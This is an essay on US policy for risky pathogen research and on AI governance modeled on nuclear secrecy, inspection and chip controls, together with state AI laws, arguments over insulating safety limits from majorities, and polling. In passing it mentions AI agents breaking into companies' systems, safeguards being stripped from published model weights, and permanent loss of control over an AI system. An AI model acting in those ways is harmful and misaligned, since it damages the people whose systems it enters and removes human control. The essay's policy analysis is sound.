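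Pew has also asked how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in 2023, then rose to 76 percent in 2024. Arguments over masks, vaccines and school closures probably contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the dispute over the virus's origin. The question also covers scientists in general, so the results don't show confidence in virologists separately.

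### A state ban and a federal compromise

In 2023, Florida's legislature banned research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The ban applies regardless of funding source, so it covers private research that federal funding rules don't reach. It probably stopped very little research, since Florida wasn't a center for such work. Wisconsin legislators proposed a ban that year too. The University of Wisconsin, where one of the two controversial bird flu projects had taken place, opposed the bill, and it didn't pass.

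The Biden administration published a new federal policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy was a response to the pandemic and to concerns about research in Wuhan. It would have required special reviews for more experiments, including some with pathogens on the select-agent list, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Institutions had a year to prepare.

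People on both sides of the argument mostly liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but complained that the government still wouldn't give the public details of the risky research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had worried about hampering useful research, was also fairly optimistic, though she thought the policy's success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

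### An order first and definitions later

The 2024 policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work, and in June it began suspending or ending existing projects. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts thought its wording could stop research that wasn't especially risky.

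The order was meant to tighten oversight, but in the meantime it left scientists unsure which rules applied. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

The NIH's list of suspended projects raised more doubts about the policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 and about half concerned tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, so long delays to this research could do serious harm.

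The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for any research that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A new federal group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

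The 2026 policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after a review confirms that it doesn't belong in the first. An experiment belongs in the first category if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and in the second if it only "could potentially" lead to one. Scientists have to choose the right category before applying for money. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected case can lose federal funding for up to five years.

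The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the difference between the categories was ambiguous and the penalties high. The society has an interest in keeping its members' research funded, but Lipsitch, who had spent years asking for stricter rules, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall, who had been hopeful in 2024, thought the government now intended "to put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research.

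### Who reviews the research now

ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, defends the new policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It says the government has replaced several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard", and that an independent review body will help restore public trust.

The standard isn't clear yet, but the review body is an improvement in some ways. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said their work wasn't dangerous. This makes it harder for an agency to keep a project away from outside reviewers, which was a major weakness of the 2017 system.

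Calling the body "independent" is an overstatement, however. The agencies that fund the research set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. The president's staff must approve each agency's plan for carrying out the policy. The public has little part in the process. Universities must set up review committees of at least five people with scientific expertise, but the policy only encourages them to include someone from the local community, which Cambridge made a requirement in 1977.

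Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish their instructions for universities, though another passage in the policy gives them until January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still listed the NIH's as pending. The suspended projects can't resume until the NIH issues its instructions and the review body exists, so some scientists have waited well over a year for a decision.

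The policy also leaves out most privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The White House acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. The president could abandon the 2024 policy in a day because it wasn't a law. His own ban isn't a law either, so he can't extend it to everyone.

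### Outside pressure and its costs

Politicians had good reasons to intervene. The NIH was judging research it wanted to fund, under definitions few outsiders understood, and the 2017 panel did little to restrain it. Scientists had also dismissed a question about the pandemic in which some of them had a personal stake. The White House imposed the 2014 pause, and concern about Wuhan helped produce the 2024 policy. This suggests that outside pressure can lead to rules that both critics and researchers accept.

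The later changes are harder to defend. Trump replaced that compromise before anyone could see how it worked, and agencies stopped research long before they could tell scientists exactly what they were banning. Supporters can argue that stopping first and settling the details later made sense because a pandemic would do far more harm than a delayed grant. That justifies a short pause for the most dangerous viruses, but it does little to justify holding up tuberculosis research for more than a year.

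The public also had much less influence than this political attention suggests. Voters elected the presidents who made these decisions, but the Congressional Research Service found little public engagement on either the funding or the oversight of the research. No federal body questioned both sides for months and then recommended rules that would affect its own members, as the Cambridge board had done.

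The NIH has been more open about a related set of rules, its guidelines on genetic engineering, which grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy covering biohazards more generally. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes six regional listening sessions that the agency held before writing the draft, followed by two months of public comment. The comment period closed on October 19, and the agency hasn't yet published a final version.

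## AI rules built on nuclear and biological models

Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed AI rules modeled on many of the nuclear precedents, from secrecy laws to international inspections. Very few of these proposals have become law. American AI developers mostly work under voluntary agreements with the federal government and disclosure laws in a few states. But Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 so broadly that it may already cover some of what AI models produce.

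### What researchers have borrowed

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out works that made no recommendations about AI or only touched on a nuclear case. She found four problem areas:

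- Some works study the first years of nuclear technology. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. He therefore opposes leaving AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive, since rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for it.
- Others are about international security. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence to AI, so that no country would try to seize a decisive lead because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure.
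- Many consider international institutions and agreements, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.
- A newer group looks at safety rules within a country. One suggestion is that developers should have to show that a risk is below a set limit, as the nuclear industry does. Another is to copy nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident but often limits how much it must pay.

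Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even if the two aren't very similar. Researchers can use theories of deterrence to describe rivalry between AI powers precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. Because governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international authority, it is easier to suggest something equally ambitious for AI. Learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful.

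This is a sensible defense of the research, but Hatz selected works whose purpose was to find nuclear lessons, so it isn't surprising that they contain some. A comparison can also help people think even if it isn't evidence that a copied institution would succeed. None of her four areas covers who consents to the rules or how voters could revise them.

Fewer AI rules draw on biology. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and drew up 23 voluntary principles. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced safety levels for its models, loosely based on the containment levels for biological laboratories. The federal government sets the biological levels, but Anthropic wrote its own and has revised the policy several times. Voters have no say in such a policy, and it doesn't bind the company for long because the company can revise it.

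### Could an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the born-secret doctrine for nuclear information could apply to the text an AI model writes and perhaps to the model itself. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information.

If a model explains to a user how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may have illegally communicated Restricted Data. This might be so even if the model put the answer together from public sources, since the government successfully argued in the *Progressive* case that Howard Morland's reliance on public sources for his article was no defense.

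It is harder to decide whether the model itself is secret. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. But once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Zhang and Henderson think that if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, those weights might have been secret since the model first learned the information.

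They also consider when a developer would have, in the Act's words, "reason to believe" that a disclosure would injure the United States. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons, and a court might treat such a warning as proof that a developer knew of the danger. That would be unfortunate, because a company that studied the danger and told the public would be easier to convict than one that never studied it.

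No court has decided several of the questions on which this argument depends:

- Does the born-secret doctrine bind private people at all? The *Progressive* case didn't settle this.
- Does a developer "communicate" what its model tells a user, even if nobody at the company has seen the answer?
- Can weights count as "data" about weapons when nobody can read the information in them directly?
- Is a general warning about future models enough to show "reason to believe" that a particular disclosure would do harm?
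- Does the Act prevent states from making their own rules about nuclear information?

The argument about answers is fairly strong, at least if the model reveals something that isn't public. The argument about weights is much weaker, because the government would have to show that someone could extract the secret from them, whereas in 1979 it could point to particular passages in an article. The energy secretary or deputy secretary would also have to approve the classification personally, so one official could stop the release of a model for reasons that might be classified.

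The effect on state law is also uncertain. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might displace the nuclear part of such a law, because Congress included no clause to protect state rules. Their claim that there is no such clause is slightly too strong, because one section of the Act says it doesn't affect states' power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", although a court might decide that this doesn't apply to information.

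The Karen Silkwood case is probably more helpful to the states, because it allowed damages under state law. A state law that makes a developer pay for a disaster therefore has a better chance of surviving federal preemption than one that requires it to suppress certain nuclear facts. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Congress could settle most of this by an ordinary vote, and the Energy Department could settle some by declassifying information or publishing guidance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers at what point a model raises a secrecy problem and how to test for it. They worry particularly about smaller companies, which, unlike the largest ones, can't rely on private conversations with officials. But they doubt whether secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can soon use AI to work out the same information.

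### Classifying AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a much broader use of secrecy. They ask how the government could lawfully classify research that might lead to dangerous AI, using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They also consider a licensing system that would require developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

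Free speech is the main obstacle to classifying research. The First Amendment clearly protects academic work, and probably protects commercial research to a lesser degree. An order not to publish a paper would be a "prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. Under the Pentagon Papers decision, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

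Mark and Scher admit that this would be difficult. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 they could not point to a comparable demonstration for AI. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems. But a court would still have to believe that a particular research paper would lead directly to a catastrophe, and most research is several steps away from any harm.

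Licensing is easier to defend. Courts sometimes allow a licensing system that affects speech if it has clear standards and prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict the release of a finished model than the publication of a paper explaining how to make one.

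The president couldn't create either system alone. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political significance, and AI surely qualifies. President Joe Biden based his 2023 executive order on AI partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defense. Nobody challenged the order in court before Donald Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher think relying on that law again would be too risky.

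Congress would therefore have to make the rule in public, as it did in 1946, and could later repeal it by an ordinary vote. But Mark and Scher want the new agency to make rules faster than most agencies do. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another month or two, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from both White House reviews, and suggest that the agency could sometimes skip public comment on grounds such as national security.

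These exemptions would insulate the agency from the president, who would have less influence over each rule without the reviews, and from outsiders, who would have less chance to object before a rule took effect without public comment. After *Slaughter*, though, the president could probably still fire the agency's leaders. In the 1960s, public objections helped persuade the Atomic Energy Commission to drop its rule on private research. Such objections would be even more necessary for an agency that classified AI papers, because most people couldn't read what it had suppressed.

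Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked, since no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. But the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium is probably a bigger reason. If so, controlling physical materials is the better precedent for AI.

### International inspectors and advanced chips

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The new agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect those projects' systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict how companies used them.

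Under academic proposals, such an agency would set standards, do technical research and help countries share the benefits of AI. One plan, called "NPT+", would let a limited number of countries have the most advanced AI under common rules, while others received some of the benefits. The proposal acknowledges that this could deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without it. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained about the same kind of division for decades.

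Most of the works Hatz reviewed on an international agency also stress the limits of the model, especially the difficulty of inspecting software that changes quickly and anyone can copy. Many researchers have therefore turned to hardware. Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. Inspectors could count chips, and governments could refuse to sell them, much as they do with weapons-usable material. Under a plan called "Chips for Peace", named after President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", a group of countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stayed out.

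Mauricio Baker studied how inspectors verify nuclear agreements and thinks an AI treaty could become about as manageable to verify if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data center is harder to detect than a hidden store of plutonium. And once someone steals or publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without the many chips needed to train it.

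No treaty has created an AI inspectorate. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it only assesses evidence and can't inspect anyone. If a treaty did create an inspectorate, its amendment clause would determine who could change its rules. A clause copied from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the leading AI powers veto any amendment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute is less rigid, since an amendment that two-thirds of its members accept binds all of them.

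The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and because these controls are regulations, a president can change them quickly without a vote in Congress. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to American chips. That May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sell a powerful chip to approved customers in China if the government got 25 percent of the revenue.

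### Testing by agreement

The closest working link between nuclear secrecy and AI is a voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. A developer can't easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because its engineers aren't allowed to know what the secrets are. In 2024 Anthropic began letting the agency test its models. The agency also gave the company a list of warning signs that engineers could use without a security clearance.

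With that list they built a filter to separate alarming questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic said the filter was about 96 percent accurate in early tests and was already running on its AI model, Claude. The arrangement makes good use of knowledge that only the government has, and it required no prosecutions. But no law requires other developers to do the same, Anthropic could presumably end it whenever it wanted, and the public can't check the list.

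The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to it, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The consultancy EY reports that on May 5, 2026, the administration announced new agreements that gave the center access to leading developers' models before release.

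Trump made the government's testing of AI models' hacking ability more formal on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The public might therefore have to wait longer than a month.

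The order expressly rules out a mandatory license, and nobody can sue to enforce it. It covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at breaking into computers wouldn't be covered. It is also less transparent than the select-agent list, which is public and open to comment. Officials have good reasons to hide the questions on a hacking test, but the secrecy will make it hard for voters to tell whether they have set the threshold too high.

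A president can rewrite or revoke the order alone, and it changed considerably before Trump signed it. Tech Policy Press found that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days of early access. Then companies complained, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, raised concerns about the effect on the industry, according to NOTUS. Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21. Newsday quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

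Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had finished the testing framework by early August. AI agents had broken into companies' systems only weeks earlier. The public had more reason to worry than in May, but the tests were still voluntary.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made even looser promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement they signed on September 29 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is much easier to change than a constitution because the companies police themselves and no law requires them to keep their promises. Dario Amodei,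 Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

### What California and New York require

The binding American rules aimed specifically at the most capable models come from the states. California and New York have each passed several laws on these models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing a stricter bill, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. They must usually report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so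 a developer mainly has to publish a plan and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Legislators can change these laws like any other state law, with an ordinary majority and the governor's signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. California's technology department will recommend updates to its law's definitions every year, but the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The select-agent laws, by contrast, let two federal departments change the list themselves. Californians could entrench a stricter law by passing it as a ballot initiative, because the legislature needs voters' approval to amend an initiative unless the initiative says otherwise.

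California's legislature insulated its law from local voters by barring cities and counties from adopting new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks. A city council there couldn't add its own precautions the way Cambridge's did in 1977.

### Can Washington override the states?

Whether the state laws survive depends mostly on Congress, which has considered several ways to override them. The House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* on another attempt that November, which also failed.

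Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement suggesting that federal law might already displace some state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

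Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, because an executive order can't displace a state law unless Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power. A president can still make a state law harder to keep. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Colorado's legislators already had doubts about the law, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

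In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Insulating a rule usually makes it easier to keep than to remove, but the time limit would do the reverse, because Congress would have to vote again to keep the states out. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

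Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York have laws on some of these subjects. The bill would not affect general laws that also apply to AI, or state rules on protecting children and on the people and businesses that use AI.

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan published a summary proposing "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Federal reactor law, by contrast, stopped Minnesota from setting stricter radiation limits than the Atomic Energy Commission's. A floor would let a state's voters demand more safety, though someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. Congress hasn't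 passed either version, so for now no federal AI statute displaces California's law or New York's.

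## Arguments for and against insulating AI limits

A legislature could repeal any of today's American AI laws by an ordinary vote, and companies can walk away from their voluntary promises. Some people who fear a catastrophe want limits that are much harder to loosen. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Some AI disasters would be irreversible, so voters who allowed one couldn't correct their mistake.
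2. Voters and politicians give too little weight to disasters that are rare or have never happened.
3. Many of the victims would be foreigners, children or people not yet born, and none of them can vote.
4. Rivals will hold back only if they believe that the other side can't easily drop its own limits.

If all this is true, the argument goes, a majority shouldn't be able to relax the most important limits by an ordinary vote.

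### The argument from catastrophic stakes

A later vote could not undo an engineered pandemic that killed most people or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. This irreversibility is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits, because a panel of experts can also make an irreversible mistake. It can even count against a strict limit, because if the limit delays a cure that AI would have found, the people who die waiting can't be brought back. Those losses would be far smaller than human extinction, though they might also be far more likely.

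Some evidence suggests that voters neglect rare disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential votes with federal disaster spending, and reported in 2009 that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians therefore have a reason to put off precautions that cost money now. But in several nuclear cases, such as fallout from bomb tests and waste at Hanford, the public wanted more caution than officials did.

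The point about people without a vote is sound, but insulation does little to help them. Van Buuren objects that national control of nuclear weapons leaves out most of the people at risk, and this applies to a national agency as much as to a national election. A treaty is somewhat better because other governments have to agree to changes, although future generations still have no say.

Rivals also understandably want lasting commitments, since a government has little reason to hold back if an election could soon free its competitor from the limits. But a permanent treaty didn't restrain the Soviet Union's biological weapons program. A rival would probably care more about being able to detect a violation in time to respond than about permanence. Public support also helps, because a limit that both parties' voters want is more likely to survive a change of government.

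The conclusion also assumes that whoever controls the insulated limits will do better than a majority would, which none of the four premises states. Robert Dahl attacked that assumption.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Dahl was less certain when he first wrote about the subject, in *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953). He accepted as plain fact that democratic politics did not work effectively for atomic energy, but left open the possibility that a healthy democracy was still adjusting to something new. He thought secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that affected more lives than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian leader. Even without secrecy, the choices seemed too difficult for most of the public to understand, and traditional theories of democracy offered "no rational answer". Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016)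 reprints parts of the essay.

Dahl gave his own answer in a 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. That March he presented a condensed version in Santiago, while Chile was under military rule. In the published lecture, *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to put the public good before their own.

Physicists can estimate how many people a nuclear strike would kill, but they can't use physics to determine whether deterrence is worth the risk, which targets are permissible or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at moral questions, and he suspected that their specialized work might even dull their judgment.

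Dahl offered a choice between two strategies. One has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost everyone in the United States. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts might improve the estimates, but they have no special authority to decide which gamble the country should take. People also judge risks inconsistently. Dahl cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but most chose the gamble when the same options were worded differently. Sophisticated participants changed their minds as often as naive ones.

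The nuclear experts had also made practical mistakes. The United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, although critics warned that the Soviets would do the same. The Soviets did, which made arms control harder. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the center that would warn of an attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

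Dahl didn't object to delegation, because voters can take back a power they delegate. Guardians would hold it permanently, and only a revolution could remove them. By that definition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was never a guardian, because Congress could always rewrite its statute, and an AI agency created by ordinary law wouldn't be one either. A limit that takes a two-thirds legislative vote to change falls in between, because voters can regain control of the decision, but only with difficulty.

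His moral argument works well against rule by experts but less well against an entrenched rule. Voters could decide for themselves that nobody may build an AI system without a reliable way to shut it down, and then make that decision hard to undo. They would be using their own moral judgment, though later voters might resent being bound by it. But experts would still have to decide whether a particular system broke the rule.

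Dahl's examples of error are limited because they involve officials who were under at least some democratic control. They also don't show whether voters would have done better. Still, they suggest that secrecy can hide mistakes for years, and guardians who answered to nobody could hide them more easily.

Dahl also thought that people learn to act responsibly by making their own mistakes. This is his least convincing argument here, because a country can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. He argued more cautiously that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune, while an imperfect authoritarian government is an abomination. That is a good reason to avoid dictatorship, but a safety agency with one narrow job is very different from a dictatorship.

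### Would the public show restraint?

Dahl's faith in ordinary people would look misplaced if they were much more willing than officials to cause a catastrophe. Political scientists Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth tested this in a survey experiment in July 2015. Their paper, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, examined whether Americans had developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons and killing civilians.

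In one survey experiment, a representative sample of Americans read a fictional news story in which Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) adds that the fictional war has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would kill another 20,000 American troops, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Different groups read about different kinds of attack on the city.

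*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, the researchers' later summary, reports that 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians. When conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the bombing. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that in a third group, where the nuclear strike would kill 2 million people, almost half still preferred it and 59 percent would approve if the president ordered it. People may approve of a wartime decision they wouldn't have made themselves, so the 59 percent figure is a weaker sign of what they want.

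Another version offered a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 percent took the deal, and 40 percent still chose the nuclear strike. Preble attributes this to a desire for vengeance, since the strike was no longer necessary to end the war. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the public is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering a nuclear strike.

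Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts and Alex Montgomery of Reed College thought the experiment had pushed people toward that answer. They repeated it but let some respondents say in their own words what the country should do. According to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*, most rejected both options and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or attacking military targets. More than 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of an attack. People who had to think about law and ethics before they were asked about the strike were much less likely to support it.

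This criticism weakens the claim that Americans want to bomb cities. But in a war, a president may offer the public only two options, and few people will remind voters of the Geneva Conventions before they choose. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) have since studied how people respond to conflicting arguments about nuclear use, which is closer to a real debate. Opinions outside the United States also depend on the question asked. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, which draws on a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, found that people support having nuclear weapons as a deterrent and also want to eliminate them.

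Officials seem more restrained than the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the public and on American military officers and strategists, and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the best evidence for guardianship in this research. But members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the professionals, so better information might produce some of the same restraint.

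The professionals may also be less independent of public opinion than defenders of guardianship would like. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) gave British members of parliament and British and American government employees different figures for public support for using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. High figures made them more willing to endorse it.

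President Harry Truman and his advisers decided in secret to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only use of nuclear weapons in war, and 85 percent of Americans approved afterward. By 2015 only 46 percent called it the right thing to do. In 1945, neither the public nor the officials who knew about the bomb showed much restraint. The experiments still support the worry about victims who have no vote, since many people would accept killing 100,000 foreign civilians to save 20,000 of their own soldiers.

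### What Americans want for AI

Recent polls find that most Americans want more caution on AI. In a September 2026 poll for the Associated Press, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, while slightly fewer than half wanted it to make competing with China a priority.

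More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, while 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. It also found that 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this delayed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

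The answers change a great deal with the alternatives on offer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results:

| Choice | Stricter option | Looser option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
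| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

A campaigner could cite the first row to claim that most voters want a ban, and the second to claim that most oppose one. Support for banning local data centers also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative included safety rules.

The same caution applies to a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator exists. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with the plan in a September poll, but some of those voters may have cared mainly about the regulator.

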